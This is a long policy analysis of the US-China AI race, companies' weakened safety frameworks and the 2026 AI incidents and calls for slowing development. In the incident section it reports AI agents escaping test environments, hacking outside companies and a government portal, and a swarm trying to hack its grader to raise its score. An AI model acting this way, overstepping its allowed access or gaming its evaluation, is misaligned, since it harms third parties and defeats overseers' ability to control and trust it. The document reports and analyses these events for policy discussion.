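Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, argues that the idea of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", many of whom profit from it. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he says that the real race to human-level AI is mostly between American companies.

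Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives the fullest evidence for this view, though its author has written a paper on the subject with Ó hÉigeartaigh and so isn't an independent source. China's AI Plus programme does not mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work. The Chinese government has made no concerted move to pool the country's computing power for a single AGI effort. The developer Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. The article also repeats a New Yorker report that Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch.

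Other evidence, though, suggests that China is competing for the lead in AI. China said in 2017 that it wanted to be a world leader in AI by 2030, and its new Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba say they want to build AGI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* also points to Bank of China's announcement of 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) in AI investment and to reports that Beijing told AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States, which would suggest that it doesn't see AI as an ordinary technology. The historian Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, sees two "barely controlled" races, one among companies and one between the superpowers.

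These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because "race" can mean several things. China clearly competes for technological power and wealth. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that it increasingly competes through innovation and platforms, and notes that China installs 54% of the world's new industrial robots. The public evidence that its government is rushing to build superintelligence is much weaker, though Beijing could hide such a programme or start one later. Hatz's review of 43 works found that scholars tend to reject the term "arms race" for AI as a whole, because AI has many uses besides weapons.

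Ó hÉigeartaigh's point about companies matters more for regulation than the dispute over China's intentions. If the fiercest race is between American companies, a federal safety law would bind every leading team, so none would lose ground to another by obeying it. They could still lose ground to Chinese developers, but those developers were already behind.

### Which rules does the argument count against?

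The argument that safety rules erode a country's lead is strongest when one country acts alone and bars its developers from training a model, or using it in their own research, until officials approve. The country loses more ground if the review has no deadline, and it would lose still more if AI began to speed up research dramatically. The same rule would be much easier to defend if China accepted an equivalent one and each side could verify the other's compliance.

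Delaying only a model's public release sets a developer back less than delaying its development. The developer loses sales and feedback but can keep improving the model and using it to build the next one.

Competition with China is a poor reason to oppose broad product rules, such as the EU's requirements for hiring and credit systems, because making a bank test its lending software for bias doesn't hold back a frontier laboratory. These rules can still burden small companies and slow the spread of useful software, which may be good reasons to simplify them.

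The argument is weakest against publishing safety frameworks, reporting incidents and protecting employees who raise concerns, because none of these requires a developer to wait. Rules that make companies protect their model weights from theft should help a country keep its lead. But a law that delayed every American training run by three months could use up most of the country's present lead, and its supporters would have to show that the danger it prevented justified the loss.

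## What did the shift do to safety work at AI companies?

Sixteen companies promised in Seoul in May 2024 to publish a safety framework, and four more joined later. Publishing a framework doesn't delay a model, so companies should have been able to keep this promise even in a race. By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, 12 of the 20 had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

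Three of the twelve companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had released detailed policies before the other signatories, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted only four companies with frameworks that September, and most of the rest published theirs around the February 2025 deadline.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had published no framework: 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu from China, Inflection AI from the United States, Mistral from France, and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM had only summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Zhipu and Mistral still had no framework in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

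### How outsiders scored the companies

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, published grades nine days after the deadline. It found that ten of the original 16 signatories had failed to meet every part of the promise. Anthropic got the best grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. Because the grades came so soon after the deadline, they don't show whether a company was late or never meant to publish.

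In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) from the non-profit SaferAI scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance. Firm commitments ("we will") score higher than tentative ones ("we may consider"). Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, with 26% for identifying risks, 21% for analysing them, 41% for reducing them and 49% for governance. The median overall score was 18%, and Cohere had the lowest, 8%.

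A company that copied the best existing answer to every one of these criteria would score 54%, three times the median, so much of the shortfall comes from companies not adopting what their peers already promise. Low scores also partly reflect how young the field is, since some criteria may require methods that nobody has invented yet.

The scores are based on what companies publish, so a careful company with a thin document scores worse than one that promises a lot and does little. Readers of a document also cannot tell whether the company has set its danger threshold too high to catch anything. SaferAI helped to write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third with 24%. The study also leaves out signatories that published nothing, so its median overstates how well the group did as a whole.

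Companies look better when researchers compare them with their own promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on pledges they had made to the Biden administration. The top six each scored at least 66%, and all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes guidance on meeting such commitments.

The Future of Life Institute's index covers companies' practices as well as their documents. The institute's staff collect public evidence and survey answers on 37 indicators, and outside experts grade each company in six areas, from risk assessment to governance. Each expert decides how to weight the indicators, and the institute averages the grades on a scale from 0 to 4.3. The table compares the July 2026 results with the December 2025 results in the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

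| Company | SaferAI score | Index, December 2025 | Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 33% | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 21% | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | No framework | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba | Not a signatory | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 16% | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | Not a signatory | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | No framework | Not graded | 0.33 |

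Seven of the eight companies in both editions scored lower in July, but the drops for the top three are too small to mean much. The institute had also added indicators on serious incidents and military use, and one reviewer was new. The drops of about half a point for xAI and DeepSeek are harder to attribute to these changes.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the panel includes prominent researchers and advocates who share the institute's concerns about advanced AI. Only five of the nine companies answered the survey. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises open models, because the businesses that use them can add their own safeguards. An earlier edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2025), acknowledged that Chinese corporate culture puts less emphasis on the self-governance and disclosure the index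 rewards. The 2026 edition also mistakenly lists Google DeepMind's framework as only partly implemented, although the company said in its survey answer that it is fully implemented.

### Promises that depend on rivals

A safety framework matters most when following it would make a company lose its place in the market. Since early 2025, three leading developers have rewritten the part of their frameworks that covers this situation.

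| Company and date | Before | After | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No release if the risk after safeguards is above "medium" | "May adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Shifts in the frontier landscape |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Safety case "will be updated"; no provision on rivals | Safety case "may be updated if deemed necessary"; can weigh added risk against competitors' models | No clear justification |
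| Anthropic, February 2026 | Policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safeguards fall behind | Sets stricter industry-wide standards but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally" | Acting alone may not make the world safer |

OpenAI attached four conditions to its new clause. It would first confirm that the risk landscape had changed, announce the adjustment, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism, but the conditions make it narrower than its opening line suggests, and outsiders should know if OpenAI uses it because the company promised to announce any change.

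The condition about overall risk is the weak one because, once one company has released a dangerous system, the next can argue that releasing another adds little risk. If several companies made that argument in turn, the small increases could add up to a large one.

In the same revision, OpenAI added testing categories for models that could copy themselves or conceal their abilities, but stopped specifically evaluating persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). Its recent models had already reached "medium" risk on persuasion. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework again, after an unreleased model had breached another company's systems (Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026)).

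Google DeepMind made the thresholds in its safety framework vaguer. Stelling and colleagues compared versions 2.0 and 3.0 of the framework. Version 2.0 gave an example of a dangerous acceleration of AI research, which was twice the pace of 2020 to 2024. Version 3.0 refers only to "historical rates". Google DeepMind also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", so outsiders can no longer tell who decides. However, it extended the framework to cover harmful manipulation and models that only its own staff use.

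xAI's changes were blunter. In February 2025 it promised outside tests of its safeguards and immediate notice to law enforcement in an emergency. In its August version it said that it "may" do such things.

### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic's policy was the model for the others, and the company blamed politics for part of its reversal. Under the original policy, introduced in September 2023, a model that crossed a capability threshold required matching safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic would pause development if it couldn't put them in place in time. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, in which the duty to pause was only implicit.

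That promise already had an exception before 2026. In the May 2025 version, Anthropic said it might lower its own requirements if a rival without equivalent safeguards posed the same danger, because Anthropic's model would then add little to the total risk. It would then admit how high the overall risk was and press the American government to regulate.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could compress two years of AI progress into one, it recommends that every developer make a strong argument that even a state-backed team couldn't use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security research projects, keep logs of critical development work, test Claude's behaviour and publish the findings for outside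 review, but it doesn't promise to meet the standard it recommends.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons: tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate was "anti-regulatory", and a single company might be unable to put the strictest safeguards in place alone. For example, a report from the research institute RAND said that protecting model weights from the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. An Anthropic executive gave TIME a more commercial version of the argument, saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted by Semafor).

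Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It conceded that this situation had "not yet arisen". The race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman gives some reason to doubt the argument, because in the model a rival that is well ahead has less need to take risks. The argument is strongest if Anthropic's rivals would be careless even if no one was close behind them.

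In return for the weaker promise, Anthropic must now publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances, and grade its own progress against public safety goals. These reports give outsiders more to check than the old policy did, but they don't oblige anyone to stop. Anthropic revised the policy three more times by the end of May. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, still has an appendix of commitments that depend on what competitors do.

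### Testing time and missing reports

OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that some testers had only days to test OpenAI's newer models. The Decoder noted that OpenAI released its revised framework, which relies more on automated tests, shortly after reports of the shorter testing times.

A shorter test isn't always worse, since software can now run a model through thousands of questions overnight. But some risks have to be studied through slow experiments with people. To learn whether a model helps novices do dangerous laboratory work, researchers have to watch novices attempt the work with and without the model. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial of this kind and found the results ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The Future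 of Life Institute found no such trial for any of the flagship models in its 2026 index.

Testing before public release also misses the risks from earlier use inside the company. OpenAI told the institute that outside testers had finished only after a period of broad internal use. A model that might sabotage research or copy itself could do so during that period.

AI companies published several safety reports late or not at all. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but took about three weeks to publish its model card, a document describing a model's abilities and tests. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a separate safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. In July xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although the company had promised in its framework to share test results. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4's hacking abilities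 also exceeded limits in xAI's draft framework. The final framework, published a month later, no longer contained those limits.

These cases show that companies sometimes launched models before publishing the safety documentation. We can't tell from them how often this happened. We also can't tell whether any company skipped the tests, because a company may run a test without publishing the results.

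### Staff, money and computing power

The best-known promise of resources for safety failed before the 2024 American election. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people, and said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to this work. Both leaders of the team left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that month that the team had never received the promised computing power. When Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024, the company also disbanded the team he led, which advised on its readiness for more powerful AI.

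Departures are a poor measure of how much safety work a company does. Leike left OpenAI for Anthropic and continued the same research there, so the field did not lose his work. More safety staff resigned from leading companies in 2026, but resignations get far more attention than the hiring of replacements.

Headcounts would be better evidence, but hardly any companies publish them. The Future of Life Institute asked companies how many technical staff worked mainly on safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams but gave no numbers. Only Zhipu gave a figure, "10+", for a group that works on immediate product safety. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate what share of staff, money or computing power goes to safety, or whether that share rose or fell after 2024.

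In its survey answer, OpenAI instead pointed to its non-profit foundation, which promised in March 2026 to invest at least $1 billion within a year, with resilience to AI as one main focus. That is a lot of money for the field. By comparison, METR's *Progress Report* (2025) estimates that each of the group's three main lines of work could make good use of about $5 million in 2026. But the foundation's money also covers health research, and the pledge doesn't show how much the company itself spends on safety.

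### What became stronger

Companies added real safeguards while loosening their promises. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its stricter protections against chemical and biological weapons. These include classifiers, which are separate AI models that scan users' questions and Claude's answers and block dangerous material. Anthropic can exempt approved users who need such information for legitimate work, and it pays people who find ways around the blocks. It later said the protections had proved feasible at a reasonable cost, which is evidence that a company can adopt serious safeguards without crippling itself.

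Anthropic would probably have introduced these protections whatever governments were saying. In 2023 it wrote the rule that required them, and its models came close to the rule's threshold in 2025. A company that sells to large businesses also has strong commercial reasons to keep its models from helping anyone start an epidemic. Other developers reached similar conclusions about their own models within months.

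Outside testing grew too. METR assessed GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before OpenAI released them, and reviewed Anthropic's report on whether its models might sabotage the company's work. METR staff also helped write two standards, one on what companies should disclose about their tests and one on the access and independence outside testers need. Some of this would have happened anyway, since METR was testing models before the Seoul summit and developers want reassurance they can show to customers.

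Companies' safety evaluations are weakest on independence. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found almost no truly independent review of them, and some developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, offer to pay their testers. A tester who depends on a company for access and income has a reason to soften criticism, even if the contract allows publication.

Researchers also agreed on priorities across the political divide. In April 2025, two months after the Paris summit, more than 100 researchers, including some from American and Chinese institutions and leading AI companies, met in Singapore. The resulting *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* divides safety research into three parts: assessing risks, building systems that people can trust, and keeping control of systems after release. If an AI agent ran a company's accounts, for example, researchers would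 test whether it could commit fraud, try to make it honest, and look for ways to detect and stop it if it cheated anyway.

The agenda also identified research that rivals could share because all would benefit, such as ways to verify compliance with an agreement. It provided no funding and imposed no obligations. Most of these researchers would have worked on the same problems without it, so its main contribution was probably to show that Chinese and American scientists could still agree on a list of problems.

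The Seoul commitments had the clearest effect on published safety frameworks. The three leading companies already had theirs, but Amazon, Microsoft, Cohere and xAI all published one within weeks of the deadline governments had set, which they probably would not all have done without it.

### Government priorities or commercial pressure?

Commercial pressure alone can explain much of the retreat. OpenAI's superalignment team broke up while Biden was president, his reporting rules were in force and ministers were about to meet in Seoul. OpenAI's April 2025 clause refers to other developers' releases, not to government policy. A company's nationality also doesn't predict its score in the 2026 index well. Mistral, based in the EU, scored lowest, and the two highest-scoring companies are American.

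The best direct evidence that government priorities mattered is Anthropic's explanation. It wrote that policy had "shifted toward prioritizing AI competitiveness and economic growth", and that it had hoped governments would impose the later safeguards on everyone. When that looked unlikely, it dropped its promise to meet them alone. The account is plausible, but it suits Anthropic, because a company that wants to loosen a burdensome promise would rather blame government policy than its own ambitions.

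Governments influenced the companies more directly as customers. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all dropped earlier bans on military use, according to the Future of Life Institute, and sought defence work. Defence ministries created the demand for this work. But the companies' change in policy began before Trump returned to office, and the contracts were attractive commercially as well as politically.

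The timing of the framework changes alone does not show that the policy shift caused them. OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all loosened their rules after January 2025, but xAI had no framework to loosen before then. Models also began to approach the danger thresholds in 2025, so promises that had required nothing of companies in 2023 were becoming hard to keep just as the politics changed. There are too few companies, all exposed to the same events, to separate the effects of these two changes statistically.

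OpenAI published an additional Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit California's law and the EU's code, and several other developers expanded their frameworks as the legal deadlines approached. Over the same period, the four leading American developers weakened or dropped pledges to pause, which no law required. This rough comparison suggests that governments could have preserved more of the Seoul promises by making them binding. It isn't proof, because publishing a document is also much easier than pausing, and companies might have published frameworks and backed away from their pause pledges under any government.

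## Did the AI incidents of 2026 bring safety back to the top of the agenda?

One explanation for the turn to competitiveness is that nobody had seen AI do serious damage by early 2025. The events of 2026 offer a rough test of this explanation, because AI agents broke into several companies' systems and a government website that year. If governments had turned away from safety mainly because the dangers looked imaginary, they should have changed course once some of those dangers became visible. They had less reason to do so if they cared mainly about growth or China.

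### What went wrong

Models became much better at hacking within a few months. The UK's AI Security Institute tests this on simulated company networks, and until April 2026 no model had beaten even the small, weakly defended one. On 1 December the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over its hardest network, without human help, in every completed run. The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because nobody was defending the network, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start.

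By then models had also attacked real targets. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a closed test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). They included Modal Labs and Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models. The agents were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test, and nobody had asked them to attack either company.

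Anthropic, Meta and Google later confirmed that their own models had entered real systems during tests. Anthropic disclosed four such cases between July and September. Its staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, though it found no attempt to hide their actions.

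In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it only in September. Information Age reported that the prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but the duty may not cover cases like these. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* notes that OpenAI did not report an incident in May involving RubyGems, a software repository, and has not said whether it told European officials about the Australian breach. The institute thinks legal uncertainty about what the duty covers may be part of the reason.

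OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to pause model training. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and says it can halt a job's output within 35 seconds. The pauses show that a leading company can stop when it wants to, but they were too short to show that it would accept a lasting slowdown.

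Some staff had lost confidence in their employers by then. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems. On 8 October Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded employees to leave the frontier companies. Leaving would be a protest against the companies' conduct, but it would also remove the people most likely to object from inside.

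An example with invented numbers illustrates how far these incidents should have changed an official's mind. Suppose the official had thought there was a 40% chance that frontier AI was very dangerous, and that incidents like these had an 80% chance of happening within a year if it was and a 30% chance if it wasn't. The official should now raise the 40% to 64%. That would justify more precautions, but it would not settle the argument, because nobody was hurt and some of the incidents came from mistakes in how people had set up the tests.

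### The calls for a slower pace

Employees of leading AI companies acted before their bosses did. On 28 July, more than 1,200 of them, including senior executives, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, 2026, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*). They wanted the ability to slow down if necessary, which is a smaller request than a slowdown. OpenAI supported the effort as a company, saying that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it (quoted by thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

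A letter dated 4 September on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) was more urgent. Its signatories called on the companies to immediately negotiate a pacing framework that outside parties could verify. They still wanted state, federal and international action, but expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for a slowdown soon, for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because models were helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of agents cooperated closely and even tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable and equally misaligned swarm could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds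 of billions of dollars in damage.

He proposed three steps:

- Each company would give outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of continuing access that employees have.
- Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law made this difficult.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China.

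Amodei thought the 2023 letter had been wrong to ask for a six-month pause. He wrote that the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones, and compared the idea to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, so he thought extra time would now be useful. His account of what a pause is for is reasonable, though in 2023 the extra time could also have gone into writing laws and training inspectors.

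Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours that Saturday. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft indicated that he agreed.

Companies had already begun asking for laws in June. Amodei argued that month that publishing safety plans was no longer enough, and that frontier models should have to pass technical tests, as aircraft do. OpenAI had published its own framework eight days earlier. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) found that OpenAI had spelled out the preemption of state laws in far more detail than the thresholds, measurements and assessors that would make federal oversight work. Preemption would remove duties the company already has under state law, though OpenAI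 may still sincerely want federal rules.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on recursive self-improvement, and the overall pace of development. Under this plan, a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, and the government could block risky training. Lawmakers would have to define "much stronger", and training compute has already proved a poor measure of capability.

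The latest appeals came at the start of December, when Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for strict limits on the same day (VandeHei and Allen, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, 2026). OpenAI's leaders said companies should prove their safety measures before building smarter systems, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), a summary of VandeHei and Allen's column.

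The table gives the status of the main responses to the incidents in early December 2026. None was a law in force.

| Response | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | 28 July | Statement |
| OpenAI's pauses and new controls | July to November | Voluntary practice |
| Company leaders' call for a slower pace | 12 September | Statement |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Announced in September | Voluntary practice |
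| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | September | Proposal before Congress |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | 29 September | Voluntary practice, if the signatories keep to it |
| EU leaders' discussion in Dublin | 13 November | Statement, mostly about investment |
| Amodei's principles for legislation | November | Proposal |
| Manchester Compact | 30 November | Proposal |

### Washington refuses to brake

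President Trump rejected the idea the day after Amodei's essay appeared. He told reporters in Ireland that he wanted to keep America's lead over China because "whoever wins with AI wins". He also said that winning would help address the risks, and that "negative forces" were raising dangers that would never happen (*US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026)). After a three-day summit with President Xi later that month, he said the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes" and compared the warnings to climate change and other supposed hoaxes (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026)).

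Trump refused to slow down, saying both that the danger was imaginary and that beating China was worth the risk. Either reason would be enough for a president to refuse, so the year is a less conclusive test than it might have been. His refusal shows that a few break-ins with little damage were not enough to change his policy, but it doesn't show which reason mattered more.

In June 2026, Trump's administration banned Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, explains that officials had to use export control law because the country had no federal law on AI safety. But that month Trump also signed an order that made government review of new models voluntary. The rules were therefore unpredictable for developers, who did not have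 to submit their models for testing but could suddenly have them banned.

David Sacks, the investor who has shaped much of Trump's AI policy, accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning that a company influences regulation to benefit itself. He told the companies to slow down if they thought their unreleased models were too dangerous, but to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He also thought fear of lawsuits was part of their motive. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that Sacks suggested Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated".

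Sacks is not the only critic to suspect regulatory capture. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) wants more regulation than Sacks does but also distrusts Amodei to design it, because Anthropic is winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Audits and resident evaluators would cost a newcomer proportionally more than they cost Anthropic. But the proposed wait would apply to whichever company had just built a much stronger model, so it would restrain the leaders first. Altman and Musk, whose companies compete with Anthropic, also support the plan. Their support makes it less likely that the plan is meant to lock in Anthropic's position, though it could still be meant to protect large companies as a group.

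Sacks is right that one company can pause alone, as OpenAI did, but Amodei says some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult, presumably because competition law restricts deals between rivals to hold back products. Fear of lawsuits is also a useful incentive, but courts usually act after the damage is done, and no company could pay for the outcome that Coxon fears.

On 29 September the White House offered self-regulation instead. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called "morally binding". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The accord asks for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Vice President Vance said the administration preferred to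 work with AI companies rather than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

Sacks said the companies were now "accepting responsibility", while Amodei called the accord only "a start". The accord refers vaguely to future laws or regulations, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving it legal force. Even so, it is a small concession from a president who was calling the danger a hoax two weeks earlier. It also has the same weakness as the Seoul commitments, since a company can abandon its promises when keeping them becomes expensive.

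Congress was more alarmed than before but acted just as slowly. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw AI far more capable than people and systems with listed "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason magazine objected that the bill would criminalise today's AI, a fair worry about any ban that relies on early warning signs. In November Casar made a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, a priority for the next Congress, when Democrats will control the House.

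The company leaders may not be the best advocates for such laws. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that lawmakers and White House officials increasingly saw these leaders as a political liability.

### Other governments

Britain moved furthest towards its 2023 position. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on all countries to agree that humans must keep control of AI, and warned that models might soon improve themselves without human direction. Britain will use its G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027, which would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

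The forum is a good choice because China and the United States both belong to it. But Business Quarter reported that Burnham wanted international principles to come before a British AI bill, although a parliamentary committee had asked in September for a bill. Britain is therefore returning to its approach at Bletchley, when it led the diplomacy but imposed no binding duties on frontier developers at home.

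EU leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI in Dublin on 13 November, after the incidents had become well known. Xinhua's account of the discussion is mostly about money. Ursula von der Leyen said Europe planned seven AI gigafactories for about €30 billion, two more than the Commission's original upper limit, and would need at least €500 billion for its wider goal of technological sovereignty. Two weeks later, the EU's envoy for industrial AI proposed raising Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15% by 2030.

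The EU had already given its officials power over dangerous models in August, so its leaders had less need for a new safety plan than Trump or Burnham did. Their discussion suggests that dependence on foreign technology remained their main worry after the incidents, not that they were indifferent to safety. In Australia, which had suffered a breach of its own, Information Age reported that the government was planning a crackdown.

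Safety returned to the top of the companies' public agenda and of Britain's diplomacy, but it did not become the top policy priority in Washington or Brussels. This counts against the idea that governments had put competitiveness first mainly because AI had not yet caused visible harm. The evidence would be stronger if the harm had been worse and if more than five months had passed, since legislatures rarely pass major laws that quickly.

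### Slowing down without losing the lead

Many people who want a slowdown now accept that America must stay ahead. Amodei promised that pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI", and wanted to keep export controls on chips. In November he rejected a full pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". The 2023 pause letter had asked all key developers to stop, whichever country was ahead.

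The condition may have been necessary to get Washington to listen, but it severely limits how much time a slowdown can add. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. By Raschka's measure, the best Chinese open-weight model was about 93 days behind the leading closed models on 3 December. A wait of 60 to 90 days would use up between two-thirds and nearly all of that lead if it delayed American progress by its full length and Chinese developers kept going. Under the same assumptions, a year's delay would leave America about nine months behind.

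Those figures probably overstate the loss. American companies have stronger models that they haven't released, and could do other work while they wait. Chinese developers also learn from American models, so they would slow down somewhat too, and export controls might hold them back further. But these advantages seem unlikely to turn three months into a year or two. To get the time he wants, Amodei needs China to slow down as well, which makes the last of his three steps essential.

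The promise to stay ahead makes that step harder. Chinese critics saw the September appeals as an attempt to preserve the American lead, and the foreign ministry called the American debate "fear-mongering", according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). The suspicion is understandable, because if Beijing accepted a slower pace while the United States kept withholding chips, it would be agreeing to stay in second place. But American advocates would lose support at home if they offered to relax the chip controls.

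Commercial rivalry limits the slowdown in much the same way. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years, which they will have to earn back. In its leaked share prospectus, Anthropic set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Altman said OpenAI would delay its share sale until it could make confident safety decisions, but the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI over safety in 2024, told Mills that companies should stop using their computing power to improve models. Few executives seeking this much investment could agree to that unless a law also stopped their competitors.

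Altman suggested that Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety. Trump ruled out combining the two countries' efforts, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." Yet Amodei credits the White House with steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Like the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, a hotline requires neither country to slow its AI development, which may be why both could accept it.
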